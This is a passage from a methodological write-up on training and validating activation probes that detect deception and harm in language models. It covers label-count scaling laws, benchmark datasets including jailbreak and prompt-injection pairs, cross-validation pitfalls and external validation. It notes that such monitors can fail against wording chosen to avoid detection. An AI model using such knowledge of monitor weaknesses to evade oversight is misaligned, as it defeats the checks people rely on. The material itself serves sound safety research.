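In the earlier numerical example, with λ = 150 and 300 examples, the high-variance direction has a multiplier of 4/4.5, or 0.89, and the low-variance direction has one of 0.0025/0.5025, or 0.005. Suppose that a probe has 10 high-variance directions and 4,086 low-variance ones. Its effective degrees of freedom are about 29, with 20 coming from the low-variance directions. Putting 29 into the shrinkage formula gives about 360 transcripts, instead of the 50,500 it gives for all 4,096 directions.

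That number is more sensible, but it isn't a requirement, because effective degrees of freedom measure how freely the weights can fit the training data, not how close the probe's direction is to the right one. The developer can make the effective degrees of freedom as small as they like by raising lambda, and the formula would then give a sample size near zero. But with a very large lambda, the probe's direction approaches the difference between the two class averages, which the developer still has to estimate from the transcripts.

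Developers also have to estimate lambda from the data. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2021), in *Penalization and shrinkage methods produced unreliable clinical prediction models*, point out that the best penalty is uncertain when the dataset is small, so penalised models are least reliable on the small datasets where developers most need them. However, *Penalized Regression Methods With Modified Cross‐Validation and Bootstrap Tuning* found that, with improved ways of choosing lambda, ridge models gave better probabilities than unpenalised ones at sample sizes close to the recommended minimum. The paper still advises researchers always to collect at least that minimum, which is out of reach for 4,096 raw inputs.

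Clinical statistics has no established formula for how many labelled examples a penalised probe needs. *Statistical analysis of high-dimensional biomedical data* notes that sample-size guidelines are not tailored to ridge regression, and that researchers rarely use the alternatives, which need pilot data or assume that the inputs are independent. Riley, Whittle and colleagues (2026) have since set out a more general approach that covers penalised regression in *A general sample size framework for developing or updating a predictive algorithm*. A developer who already has some labels can also measure how quickly a probe improves as more are added.

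### Measuring the learning curve

A learning curve plots a classifier's performance on new examples against the number of examples used to train it. Wu and Wei measured such curves for 20 language models from five families, ranging from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They trained each probe on ten different numbers of labelled examples, from 32 to a million, repeated each run with three random draws of training examples, and tested on 36,000 examples.

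No public dataset was both large and hard enough for this, so they built six. Each consists of minimal pairs, two examples that differ only in the words that decide the label.

- **Truth.** The pair states a fact from the Wikidata knowledge base correctly and incorrectly, for example that Bruce Darnell served in the United States Army or in the Marine Corps.
- **Sycophancy.** A user asserts the true or the false version and the assistant agrees in identical words. The label is whether the assistant has agreed with something false.
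- **Policy violation.** The same content appears with a rule it breaks and with a rule it doesn't break.
- **General harm.** Claude rewrote harmful requests from public sources and gave each a harmless twin. A question about printing passable "twenty pound" notes at home becomes one about "stage money" notes.
- **Jailbreak.** Both requests of a harm pair sit inside the same text designed to make a model comply, or in the same simple code.
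- **Prompt injection.** Both requests sit inside the same email, web page or other data that an AI agent might read.

Because the two examples share their topic, length and format, a probe can't use these to tell them apart, but other cues remain. While Claude was writing the harm pairs, a program tracked words that kept appearing on one side so that later pairs could use them on the other. Even after further corrections, 7,377 more pairs had "never" only in the harmful request than had it only in the harmless one, out of more than half a million pairs. In Truth, the test facts come from kinds of relation, such as marriages or given names, that the training facts don't include, which makes it a harder test than one on more data of the same kind.

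Wu and Wei compared two types of probe. The last-token probe is a ridge-penalised logistic regression on one layer's activation at the last token. The all-layer probe, which Anthropic developed for its Constitutional Classifiers++ system, scores every token using the activations of all layers and takes the highest smoothed score. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the last-token probe has 3,584 weights and the all-layer probe has 100,352.

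### Two laws

In both laws the error is 1 − AUROC, so guessing gives 0.5. With a million labels, the error falls as a power of the model's size:

E(*N*) = *A N*^(−α)

Here *N* is the number of parameters in billions. For the all-layer probe on Truth with Qwen2.5 models, *A* is 0.147 and α is 0.216, so each doubling of model size multiplies the error by 0.86. The measured error fell from 0.18 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.056 at 72 billion, and no model was more than 0.012 from the fitted line.

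With fewer labels, the error lies somewhere between 0.5 and this floor. If *D* is the number of labels,

E(*N*, *D*) = E(*N*) + (0.5 − E(*N*)) × *B* / (*B* + *D*√*N*)

The fraction at the end is the share of the gap between guessing and the floor that the probe has yet to close. It equals one half when *D* is *B*/√*N*. With *B* = 3,427, that is about 1,240 labels for the 7-billion-parameter model and 400 for the 72-billion-parameter one. Over 70 measurements, the law's typical error is 0.030 and its largest is 0.115.

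The same two forms fit the other families and tasks, but with different constants. Doubling the model size multiplies the error on Truth by 0.76 for Qwen3.5 and by 0.93 for Ministral-3. At 8 billion parameters, the number of labels needed to get the error halfway to its floor ranges from about 140 for Qwen3.5 to 1,200 for Qwen2.5. A developer therefore has to fit the constants on several smaller models of the same family before using the laws.

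Wu and Wei tested the laws by fitting them to the smaller models in a family and predicting the error of the next size up. At the largest label counts, 72% of predictions were within 0.02 of the measured error and 97% were within 0.05. The laws' predictions were within 25% of the measured error in 72% of cases, compared with 49% for assuming that the next model would have the same error as the last. Over whole learning curves, which include small label counts, only 47% of predictions were within 0.02, so the laws are least precise at the small label counts that most probe developers use.

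The laws are more useful for choosing between options. In 45 cases where either more labels or a larger model was clearly the cheaper way to reach a target, using the laws to choose gave the cheaper option 33 times. Extrapolating the current model's learning curve gave it only 18 times. Using the laws to choose a probe type gave the better one, or one almost as good, in 82% of 200 cases.

The results also show that a probe with more inputs can need fewer examples. From the smallest Qwen2.5 model to the largest, the number of weights in the all-layer probe rises from 21,504 to 655,360, yet the number of labels it needs to get halfway to the floor falls from 8,177 to 243. Under the clinical formula, *n* would grow thirtyfold if the signal stayed equally strong. The signal is evidently stronger in larger models, presumably because they represent the truth of a statement more distinctly.

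### What 300 labels can achieve

For the all-layer probe and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model (7.62 billion by exact count), the error floor is 0.147 × 7.62^(−0.216), or 0.095. With 300 labels, *D*√*N* is 828, so the remaining fraction is (4,255 − 828)/4,255, or 0.81. The predicted error is 0.095 + 0.405 × 0.81 = 0.42, which is an AUROC of 0.58. The same calculation for the 72-billion-parameter model gives an AUROC of 0.69.

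The law can be wrong by as much as 0.115, so these predictions need checking. Wu and Wei also fitted each model's halfway point separately, and those values give 0.55 and 0.74. Either way, with 300 labels this probe is close to guessing on the smaller model and mediocre on the larger one.

The last-token probe does much better with few labels. Its error falls more gradually, so fitting it requires an exponent *g* on both terms of the law's fraction, which becomes *B*^*g* / (*B*^*g* + (*D*√*N*)^*g*). For Qwen2.5 on Truth, *B* is only 304, *g* is 0.61 and α is 0.279. *A* is about 0.2, calculated from the law's predicted floor of 0.077 for the 32-billion-parameter model. The fit's largest error is 0.092.

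| AUROC on Truth with 300 labels | 7 billion parameters | 72 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| All-layer probe, shared law | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| All-layer probe, halfway point fitted per model | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Last-token probe, shared law | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Last-token probe, halfway point fitted per model | 0.75 | 0.88 |

A developer with 300 labels should start with the simple probe, because on the 32-billion-parameter model the all-layer probe overtook it only at about 9,100 labels, close to the 9,300 the laws had predicted. Collecting a few hundred more labels would help only a little. On the 7-billion-parameter model, the law predicts that the last-token probe will reach an AUROC of 0.78 with 600 labels and will need about 5,000 to reach 0.85.

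These estimates may be too low for current models, though the evidence differs between the two probes. With the all-layer probe, Qwen2.5 needs the most labels of the five families to get halfway to its floor, and the law gives an AUROC of about 0.80 for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model with 300 labels. With the last-token probe, Gemma-4, OLMo-3 and Ministral-3 all need more labels than a Qwen2.5 model of the same size to get halfway. However, these laws come from base models, which have not been trained as assistants. When Wu and Wei applied the last-token probe to the assistant versions of Qwen2.5, in all 56 comparisons the error was lower than the base-model law predicted, by an average of 0.084.

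The property matters at least as much as the model. For the all-layer probe on the 7-billion Qwen2.5 model, Wu and Wei's measured curves give these label counts:

| Dataset | AUROC of 0.80 | AUROC of 0.85 | AUROC of 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General harm | 96 | 330 | 920 |
| Prompt injection | 250 | 1,600 | 8,200 |
| Sycophancy | 870 | 1,400 | 3,000 |
| Policy violation | 2,600 | 11,000 | 220,000 |
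| Jailbreak | 5,000 | 61,000 | not reached |
| Truth | 6,200 | 16,000 | not reached |

The harm and jailbreak datasets use the same pairs of requests, but the jailbreak dataset wraps them in distracting text or code, which raises the number of labels needed for an AUROC of 0.80 from 96 to 5,000. None of the six datasets contains a model's own attempts to deceive. The sycophancy dataset is perhaps the closest, but the researchers wrote the assistant's replies in advance, so the model had no intention that a probe could detect.

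### Why public datasets seem to need so few labels

Many published probes score above 0.9 after training on a few dozen examples, which is hard to reconcile with a score of 0.58 after 300. Wu and Wei applied the same procedure to 26 public safety datasets. On 14 of them, they could also test a bag-of-words classifier, which uses no language model and relies only on which words and two-word phrases a text contains. Its AUROC was between 0.70 and 1.00 on all 14.

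On the same 14 datasets, the all-layer probe had a median AUROC of 0.90 with 32 labels. On Truth, with the same number of labels, it was close to chance. Both results used the same probe and the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, so the difference must come from the data. In the public datasets, the positive and negative examples tend to use different vocabulary, and a probe can pick this up from very few examples. The high score shows that 32 labels are enough to separate those two collections of text, but not that they are enough to learn what harm or deception is.

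The probes may not have relied on vocabulary, since a probe that detects the harm itself could get the same score. Vocabulary can also be a useful cue. Most people who ask how to build a bomb use the word "bomb", so a probe that has learned such words may work well on ordinary traffic. But it would fail against people who choose their words to avoid detection, who are the people developers worry about most.

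Minimal pairs, by contrast, tend to underestimate how well a probe will perform in real use. Every harmless request in these datasets is a near copy of a harmful one, whereas most harmless requests in real use look nothing like harmful ones. A probe with an AUROC of 0.75 on minimal pairs could therefore do considerably better on real traffic. The two kinds of dataset are best treated as an easy test and a hard one, with performance in use likely to fall between them.

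The developer with 300 transcripts can plot a learning curve by training on 32, 100 and 200 of them and testing on the rest. If the AUROC is still rising at 200, more labels should help. If it is already near 1 with 32 transcripts, the most likely explanation is that the deceptive transcripts share some obvious feature, such as an instruction to lie. More transcripts of the same kind would add nothing, and the developer would do better to write minimal pairs.

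### When there are only a few positives

The label counts so far are for training sets with equal numbers of both classes, but developers rarely have that balance for real misbehaviour. Tyagi and Heimersheim tested whether extra negatives can make up for a shortage of positives. They trained probes on Gemma-2-9B to identify spam emails, and probes on Llama-3.3-70B to identify dishonest answers in MASK, a test that first establishes what a model believes and then pressures it to say something else. They varied the number of positives from one upwards, and used either the same number of negatives or a large fixed number (1,750 for spam and 340 for honesty). They tested all the probes on balanced data.

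The extra negatives helped when positives were very scarce. The table gives the average improvement over balanced training for the five probe designs with the highest AUROC.

| Task and number of positives | Change in AUROC | Change in true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Spam, 1–10 | +0.045 | +9.3 points |
| Spam, 50–150 | 0.000 | +1.5 points |
| Honesty, 1–10 | +0.055 | +3.4 points |
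| Honesty, 50–150 | +0.007 | +4.1 points |

A difference-of-means probe shows why adding negatives helps and why the gain is limited. If each coordinate has a variance of 1, the estimated difference between the class averages has an error variance of 1/(number of positives) + 1/(number of negatives) in each coordinate. With five of each, that is 0.4. Raising the negatives to 1,750 reduces it to about 0.2, the same as having ten of each. After that, only more positives can reduce it much further. Starting from 150 of each, raising the negatives to 1,750 still cuts the variance by nearly half, but the variance is already so small that the probe gains little.

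Tyagi and Heimersheim also asked GPT-4o mini to write more spam emails modelled on the real ones. Doubling the number of positives with these generated emails raised the AUROC by 0.026, about as much as doubling the number of real emails. Increasing the number of positives 10 or 20 times made the probes worse, probably because they began to learn the style of the generated emails, some of which were very similar.

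Both methods helped less on data from a different source than the training examples. On spam text messages, probes trained on one to ten positive emails gained 0.012 in AUROC from the extra negatives, but their true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate fell by 3.1 points. With 50 to 150 positives, the extra negatives made both measures worse. The researchers also acknowledge that spam is an easy property for a modern language model to represent. Their figures are averages over ten random draws of the training examples, but a developer who has caught a model misbehaving three times has only one draw, and all three incidents may be of the same kind.

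## Estimating performance from the same few hundred examples

The developer needs the same 300 transcripts both to train the probe and to estimate how well it will perform on new transcripts of the same kind. Statisticians have several ways of getting a realistic estimate from a small dataset, which differ in how much data they waste and in whether they account for the choices the developer made while building the probe.

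### A single held-out split

The simplest method is to set aside 60 transcripts at random, 30 of each class, train on the other 240, and compute the AUROC on the 60 once. This gives an unbiased estimate of that particular probe's performance, as long as the developer made every choice without looking at the 60. If the developer then retrains on all 300, the estimate will be slightly too low for the new probe. On the learning curve for the simple last-token probe in the previous section, going from 240 labels to 300 raises the AUROC by about 0.01.

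The bigger problem is precision. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, gave a formula for the standard error of an AUROC, the typical distance between the measured value and the true one. With *A* for the AUROC, *n*₁ deceptive transcripts and *n*₀ honest ones, it is

SE = √{ [*A*(1 − *A*) + (*n*₁ − 1)(*Q*₁ − *A*²) + (*n*₀ − 1)(*Q*₂ − *A*²)] / (*n*₁*n*₀) }

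*Q*₁ is the chance that two random deceptive transcripts both score above a random honest one, and *Q*₂ is the chance that one random deceptive transcript scores above two random honest ones. If the scores follow exponential distributions, *Q*₁ = *A*/(2 − *A*) and *Q*₂ = 2*A*²/(1 + *A*). The approximation also works well when the scores have other distributions. *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 1* compared it on 40 drug-screening datasets with a method that uses the actual scores, and the two agreed closely.

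For an AUROC of 0.95 on the 60 transcripts, the formula gives a standard error of √[(0.0475 + 0.0656 + 0.6711)/900], or 0.030. The test contains 900 pairs of one deceptive and one honest transcript, and if these were independent, the standard error would be only 0.007. But each transcript appears in 30 pairs, so one odd transcript affects many comparisons.

| AUROC | 30 of each class | 100 of each class | 150 of each class |
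|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.030 | 0.016 | 0.013 |
| 0.80 | 0.058 | 0.031 | 0.026 |
| 0.50 | 0.075 | 0.041 | 0.033 |

The usual 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors either way, would extend above 1 here. *Machine Learning for Clinical Outcome Prediction After Transcatheter Aortic Valve Replacement*, a review of models for heart-valve patients, avoids this by calculating the interval for the logarithm of *A*/(1 − *A*) and converting its endpoints back to *A*. This gives an interval of 0.85 to 0.98 for the probe. A developer who reports 0.95 from 60 transcripts therefore can't rule out that the probe orders about one pair in seven wrongly.

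### Why clinical methodologists advise against it

Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, tested random splits on data from 20,207 patients in a trauma trial, 3,089 of whom died within 28 days. They drew 500 samples at each of several sizes and fitted a model with four real predictors and ten that were pure noise. A model fitted to all the patients had an AUROC of 0.815. With samples of 200, split into 140 patients for training and 60 for testing, the test AUROC was usually lower and varied widely, because the split left too few patients to fit a good model or to measure how good it was.

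They also object that a researcher who dislikes the result of a random split can reshuffle the data until a better one turns up. Splitting is also of little use in a large sample, where overfitting is slight, though it may do no harm there. In *Empirical evaluation of internal validation methods for prediction in large-scale clinical data*, a model of suicide risk trained on half of a very large dataset did as well on later patients as one trained on all of it.

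The advice has had limited effect. *Sample size requirements are not being considered in studies developing prediction models* found that 54 of 119 clinical studies split their data, 39 of them at random. The *Tutorial* on clinical prediction research for venous thromboembolism also warns against validating a model on fewer than 100 events. Here the events are deceptive transcripts, and the developer has 150, so a test set that met this standard would leave at most 50 for training.

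Unlike the methods below, a locked test set prevents bias from decisions nobody can automate. For example, a developer might look at some errors, rewrite the labelling rules and try again, and a resampling program can't repeat that choice. If a colleague holds the labels of 60 transcripts and scores the final probe once, the choice can't inflate the result.

### Cross-validation and its error bars

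In five-fold cross-validation, the developer divides the 300 transcripts into five groups, or folds, of 60. The developer trains a probe on four folds, tests it on the fifth, and repeats this until each fold has served once as the test set. The mean of the five AUROCs estimates the average performance of probes trained this way on 240 examples. The developer then discards the five probes and trains the final one on all 300 transcripts, so the estimate describes the training procedure rather than the final probe itself.

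The result depends somewhat on which transcripts fall into which fold. Repeating the process with, say, 20 different divisions and averaging the results removes most of that dependence. The average still depends on the 300 transcripts themselves, and it will be too high if they happen to be unusually easy.

Researchers often overlook the uncertainty from having few examples when they compute error bars. Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, trained probes to predict whether a small Qwen model would solve a programming task, using the activation at the last token of the prompt. Over 50 random splits of 444 tasks, the mean AUROC was 0.881, with a 95% interval of ±0.008. That interval describes the average over splits of these tasks, and more splits would shrink it towards zero even with no new tasks. With 178 tasks solved and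 266 failed, the Hanley-McNeil formula gives a 95% interval of at least about ±0.035 for an AUROC of 0.88.

*Cross-validation failure* (Varoquaux, 2017) used simulations to compare the cross-validated accuracy of a classifier that was right about 75% of the time with its accuracy on 10,000 new points. With 100 examples, the errors were similar to those in real brain-imaging data, where one estimate in twenty was at least 10 percentage points too high and another one in twenty was at least 10 points too low. If each prediction were independently correct with 75% probability, the same range would be about ±7 points for 100 examples and ±4 for 300. Among the 642 brain-imaging studies Varoquaux collected, the median sample size was 89.

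Error bars computed from the spread across folds were at most 0.7 times as wide as they should have been, because the folds share most of their training data, so their results are not independent. *Validating the Validation* (2019) adapted the simulation to the AUROC and also found that such error bars are often too narrow. For the 300 transcripts, a sensible lower limit on the standard error is the Hanley-McNeil value for 150 of each class, which is 0.013 at an AUROC of 0.95.

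A permutation test checks whether the probe has found anything at all, by rerunning the whole procedure on shuffled labels and counting how often it does at least as well as with the real labels. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) used this test on a probe with only 100 examples and 8,192 input features, which predicted whether Llama-3.3-70B would ask a clarifying question instead of answering. At each layer from 16 onward, the probe did better with the real labels than in any of the 200 shuffled runs, giving a p-value of 1/201, or about 0.005. The best layer had a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) of 0.866, and all the layers from 36 to 76 scored between 0.83 and 0.87. That range is safer to quote than the peak, because picking the best layer introduces its own bias.

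### The price of picking the best layer

Suppose the activations contain no information about deception. The developer trains one probe on each of the 32 layers, scores them all on the 60 test transcripts, and reports the highest AUROC. Each AUROC varies around 0.5 with a standard error of 0.075. The largest of 32 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.07 standard deviations above the mean, so the reported AUROC would average 0.5 + 2.07 × 0.075, or about 0.66.

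Real layers are not independent, because each one adds a small change to the activation it receives. If the 32 layers behaved like eight independent ones, the average would be 0.61. The bias is also smaller when the probes are good, because the standard error is lower. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) measured the bias for probes that read information about the letters in words, at 12 layers per model. Choosing the layer on the test data raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.9 percentage points, depending on the task, compared with choosing it on other data. The bias may therefore be negligible when the probe is strong and many neighbouring layers perform about equally well, but a developer with 60 test transcripts and a weak signal can't assume that it is.

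The layer is rarely the only choice. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models (2025)*, researchers trained 480 probes, one for each combination of six training datasets and 80 layers. For each training dataset, they kept the probe with the highest AUROC on one evaluation set. This is a reasonable way to choose probes as long as they then test the six they kept on other data, which they did, because the scores used for selection are not estimates of performance.

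Varoquaux shows how much the choice of analysis pipeline can inflate accuracy on a small dataset. Varoquaux took data from a well-known experiment on face and place recognition, inverted the labels in every second session so that there was nothing to predict, and ran almost 50 standard analysis pipelines on the result. Accuracies ranged from 44% to 52% with all 12 sessions, but one pipeline reached 71% with only four.

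### Nested cross-validation

The remedy is to treat the choices as part of training and repeat them every time. For the running example, it works like this:

1. Divide the transcripts into five outer folds and set one aside.
2. Divide the remaining 240 into five inner folds. For every combination of layer, token position and penalty, train on four inner folds and test on the fifth, then average the five results.
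3. Train a probe with the winning combination on all 240 transcripts and score the outer fold once.
4. Repeat for the other outer folds and average the five AUROCs.

To build the final probe, the developer repeats the selection in step 2 on all 300 transcripts, then trains on all of them with the winning settings. The nested estimate covers this whole procedure, including the search. With 32 layers, three ways of reducing the tokens to one vector and ten penalties, there are 960 combinations, which means 24,000 inner fits. A quicker option is to choose the layer with difference-of-means probes, which need no iterative fitting, as *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) did.

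Different outer folds may choose different layers. Di Cicco's procedure could pick any of eight neighbouring layers, and it chose layer 30 in 16 of the 50 splits, layer 29 in 13, layer 33 in 8, and other layers in the rest. This is harmless because all eight performed about equally well, but it would be wrong to report 0.881 as the score of layer 30. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) instead uses every layer, with a second classifier that combines the scores of one probe per layer. It trains this classifier only on scores from inner folds that the layer probes had not seen. Probes score their own training data almost perfectly, so the second classifier would otherwise have given them too much weight.

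The developer should make every choice in the inner loop, because a choice made by looking at test scores favours whatever happened to suit those test transcripts. This includes choosing the best random seed after training a probe by gradient descent from several random starting points. For the seed that splits the data, the developer should fix one in advance or average over many, because no split is better than another. In one experiment with about 17 honest dialogues, changing only the split seed moved the AUROC between 0.88 and 0.97, and some released probes came from seeds that ranked first or second of about 50.

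*Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size* (Vabalas, Gowen and colleagues, 2019) compared validation methods on pure noise, with samples of 20 to 1,000. The classifiers selected the most promising of 50 inputs and then tuned their settings. Nested cross-validation and a single held-out split both gave about 50% accuracy at every sample size. When the researchers selected inputs and tuned settings on all the data and cross-validated only the final training step, the accuracy was too high, and some of the excess remained even with 1,000 examples.

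Selecting the input features on all the data caused most of the overestimate in accuracy. With logistic regression, tuning alone on all the data detectably raised the estimated accuracy at only one of the sample sizes, so choosing only the ridge penalty this way may add little bias. Using all 300 transcripts to pick the ten of 4,096 coordinates that differ most between deceptive and honest transcripts adds much more. If the coordinates were independent noise, those ten would each differ by about 0.4 standard deviations by chance, and ordinary cross-validation of a probe on them would give an AUROC of nearly 0.8.

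Vabalas and colleagues suspect that mistakes of this kind have distorted the published results of whole research fields. Among 55 studies that used machine learning to identify autism, those with smaller samples tended to report higher accuracy (a correlation of −0.70 between accuracy and the logarithm of sample size). Selective publication would produce the same pattern, so the correlation alone doesn't show how much of the effect is due to faulty validation.

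### The bootstrap correction

Clinical statisticians often prefer a method that trains on the full sample and estimates the optimism directly. Collins and colleagues give the steps:

1. Run the whole modelling procedure on all the data and measure the model's performance on the same data. This is the apparent performance.
2. Draw a bootstrap sample, which has the same size as the original but is drawn with replacement, so some examples appear several times and others not at all.
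3. Run the whole procedure on the bootstrap sample. Measure the new model's performance on that sample and on the original data, and subtract the second from the first.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 at least 500 times and average the differences. The average is the estimated optimism.
5. Subtract the optimism from the apparent performance.

If the apparent AUROC is 0.90 and the average difference is 0.04, the corrected AUROC is 0.86. This corrected value estimates how well a model built by this procedure, from a sample of this size, will do on new cases from the same population. In the trauma data, it came closer to the full-sample value than the estimate from the split did. Collins and colleagues add that cross-validation often performs about as well.

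That experiment had 14 predictors, and the method can fail badly with 4,096. If the labels are random and the penalty is weak enough for every probe to fit its training transcripts perfectly, the apparent AUROC is 1. A bootstrap sample omits about 37% of the transcripts. A probe trained on that sample gives extreme scores to the transcripts in it and middling scores to the rest, so it correctly orders almost every pair with at least one transcript in the sample. In the remaining 13.5% of pairs (0.37²), neither transcript is in the sample, and the probe orders about half of them correctly by chance. Its AUROC on the original data is therefore about 0.93, which gives an estimated optimism of 0.07 and a corrected AUROC of 0.93, even though the probe has learned nothing.

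The developer can avoid this by testing each bootstrap probe only on the 110 or so transcripts it has not seen. The estimate will be a little low, because each probe is trained on only about 190 different transcripts. If the procedure chooses its penalty by cross-validation, copies of one transcript can also land in different inner folds. Probes that memorise transcripts then score well in the inner test, so the procedure tends to choose too weak a penalty. Repeated nested cross-validation has neither problem, so it is the better default for probes.

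### Leakage between training and test data

All of these estimates assume that a test transcript is no more closely related to the training transcripts than a new transcript would be. Small probe datasets often break this assumption. A developer may have written 30 scenarios and generated ten transcripts from each, asked a language model for paraphrases, or cut long conversations into turns. If one paraphrase is in the training folds and another is in the test fold, the probe can classify the second correctly using details of the scenario that it learned from the first.

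Medical researchers make the same mistake with repeated measurements. *Machine Learning Techniques for Developing Remotely Monitored Central Nervous System Biomarkers*, a review of studies with wearable sensors, calls it a common flaw to divide observations at random when each participant contributed several, because the result is then a poor guide to performance on new participants. Assigning whole groups to folds solves this. *LLMs Encode Relevance as a Layer-Wise Cross-Lingual Signal* (2026), which used probes to judge whether a document was relevant to a search query, put all the documents for a query in the same fold. The developer with 30 scenarios should likewise split the data by scenario. The error bars should also account for there being only 30 scenarios, because the Hanley-McNeil formula treats all 300 transcripts as independent and would give too small a standard error.

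Preprocessing can also leak information from the test fold. Many developers standardise the activations by subtracting each coordinate's average and dividing by its standard deviation. If they compute these on all 300 transcripts, the test fold influences the training. Gao and colleagues used only the training data for this step, and Di Cicco did the same when standardising the activations and reducing them to their main directions of variation. This leakage usually does little harm if the step ignores the labels, but avoiding it takes no extra effort. Leakage from steps that use the labels can do as much harm as selecting coordinates on the full dataset.

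### Why noise can score below chance

A cross-validated probe can do clearly worse than guessing on balanced data, even when the activations contain no hidden signal. Suppose a dataset has 150 deceptive and 150 honest transcripts, and leave-one-out cross-validation tests the probe on one transcript at a time. Holding out a deceptive transcript leaves 149 deceptive and 150 honest ones for training. If the activations are useless and the regularization penalty is strong, the probe predicts the more common class, "honest", and is wrong. When the held-out transcript is honest, the probe predicts "deceptive" and is wrong again, so its accuracy is 0%. Pooling the 300 scores into one AUROC also gives 0, because every deceptive transcript received a slightly lower probability of being deceptive than every honest one.

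Keeping the class proportions equal in every fold fixes this, but balancing the classes within each topic can cause a subtler version of the problem. Suppose ten transcripts concern the same company, five deceptive and five honest, and a random split puts four deceptive and two honest ones in the training folds. The probe learns to associate the company with deception, but three of the four transcripts left for testing are honest. Because the developer balanced the total, any excess of one class in the training folds leaves an equal excess of the other in the test fold.

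Contrast pairs are the extreme case of leakage between folds. If the two halves of a pair fall into different folds, the training transcript most similar to the test transcript has the opposite label. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* therefore uses "pair-aware" folds that keep both halves together. Leakage between paraphrases raises the score and leakage within contrast pairs can lower it, so in a dataset with both, the two errors may offset each other and produce a plausible but invalid score. If the AUROC is well below 0.5, the developer should check how the folds were made rather than reverse the probe's sign and report the result as a finding.

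### Would another sample have given the same alarms?

An average over transcripts can be accurate even when the individual scores are close to arbitrary. *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods* (Riley and Collins, 2023) proposes a check for this. The researcher repeats the whole modelling procedure on at least 200 bootstrap samples, applies each resulting model to the original patients, and compares every patient's new predictions with the original one. The average absolute difference summarises how much the predictions change, and a plot of all the predictions shows where they vary most.

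Riley and Collins tried this on models that predict death within 30 days of a heart attack. With all 40,830 patients in the dataset, the average difference between the original and refitted models' predictions was 0.0027. With a random 300 patients, only 21 of whom had died, it was 0.03, and a patient with an original predicted risk of 0.5 could receive anything from 0.1 to 0.8 from the refitted models. When they took 300 of 752 patients away from the training of one model and used them to adjust its probabilities, the average difference rose from 0.019 to 0.045.

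A model's AUROC can stay fairly stable across refits while its predictions for individuals vary widely. In *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness*, Riley, Pate and colleagues (2023) fitted a model to 500 patients. The AUROCs of the refitted models mostly lay between 0.77 and 0.82, but the predictions for a patient with an original risk of 0.2 ranged from about 0 to 0.8. With an intervention threshold of 0.1, some patients with an original risk of 0.2 had a 15–20% chance of falling below the threshold in a refitted model. For a probe, the equivalent is the share of refits that would reverse the decision to flag a given transcript.

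For a probe with thousands of inputs, the developer should run this check on transcripts that neither the original probe nor any refitted probe has seen. Each refitted probe has memorised about 63% of the labelled transcripts, so its scores on those will agree with the original probe's scores whether or not it has learned anything. The unseen transcripts need no labels, so the developer can use thousands of them. Good agreement would still not prove the probe right, because every refitted probe can learn the same shortcut.

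Refitting a probe may also produce a similar ranking of examples but a different direction. *From Behavior to Mechanism* fitted directions separately to two halves of its 100 examples. The two difference-of-means directions had a cosine similarity of 0.82, and the two ridge directions only 0.29, yet both methods separated the held-out half about equally well, with AUROCs between 0.89 and 0.96. At that sample size, difference-of-means is the safer choice for steering the model along the direction. Fifty test examples are too few to show which method is better for raising alarms.

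## Testing on data from another source

Nested cross-validation on the 300 transcripts estimates how well a probe will do on similar transcripts. In use, the probe will have to handle other topics, other kinds of prompt and text by people who write nothing like the developer. External validation measures how well it does on such data. Published results range from almost no drop in performance to rankings worse than guessing.

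### What makes a test external

Before an external validation, the developer freezes the probe's weights, its layer, the way it combines tokens and any threshold. The developer then tests the probe on labelled examples that come from a different source, period or setting and did not influence those choices. If a poor result leads the developer to switch layers and test again, the external dataset has become development data.

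Such a test can show two things, which clinical methodologists call reproducibility and transportability. A model is reproducible if it performs as expected on new cases similar to the old ones, such as patients admitted to the same hospital a year later. It is transportable if it also performs well in a different population, such as patients in another country. For the deception probe, a colleague could test reproducibility by generating 100 more transcripts from the developer's instructions. To test transportability, the colleague would need transcripts of a different kind of lie, such as lies a model told to win a negotiation game without being instructed to lie.

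Researchers can measure how different two datasets are by training a second classifier to tell which dataset an example came from. If this classifier does little better than guessing, the datasets are similar, and a good test result on the new data mainly shows reproducibility. If the second classifier is almost always right, the test measures transportability, although that classifier may be relying on something as trivial as a line of formatting.

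### A different mix or a different meaning

A probe's score can fall on new data simply because the new data contain harder cases. Suppose that 90% of the deceptive training transcripts are blatant lies and 10% are subtle ones. The probe has an AUROC of 0.98 for separating blatant lies from honest transcripts, and 0.75 for subtle lies. Since the AUROC is an average over pairs of deceptive and honest transcripts, the overall figure is 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.75, or 0.96. In a new source where only 20% of the lies are blatant, the overall figure drops to 0.2 × 0.98 + 0.8 × 0.75, or 0.80, even though the probe's AUROC for each kind of lie is unchanged.

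The score can also fall because the relationship between a feature and the label has changed. If every lie in the training data came from a role-play, the probe may have learned to detect role-play. On a dataset where the honest transcripts are role-plays too, it would fail to distinguish them from even blatant lies. A change in the labelling rule has the same effect, because the same activation then gets a different label.

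The developer can often tell these causes apart by computing the AUROC separately for each kind of case. If the separate figures haven't fallen, the change of mix explains the overall fall, and the developer can predict performance for any other mix. If they have fallen, the probe needs different training data. A change of mix can't push the AUROC below 0.5 as long as a higher score still goes with a higher chance of deception.

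### Tests that are only partly external

Many tests change one thing about the data and keep the rest, so a good result supports transportability only for the thing that changed.

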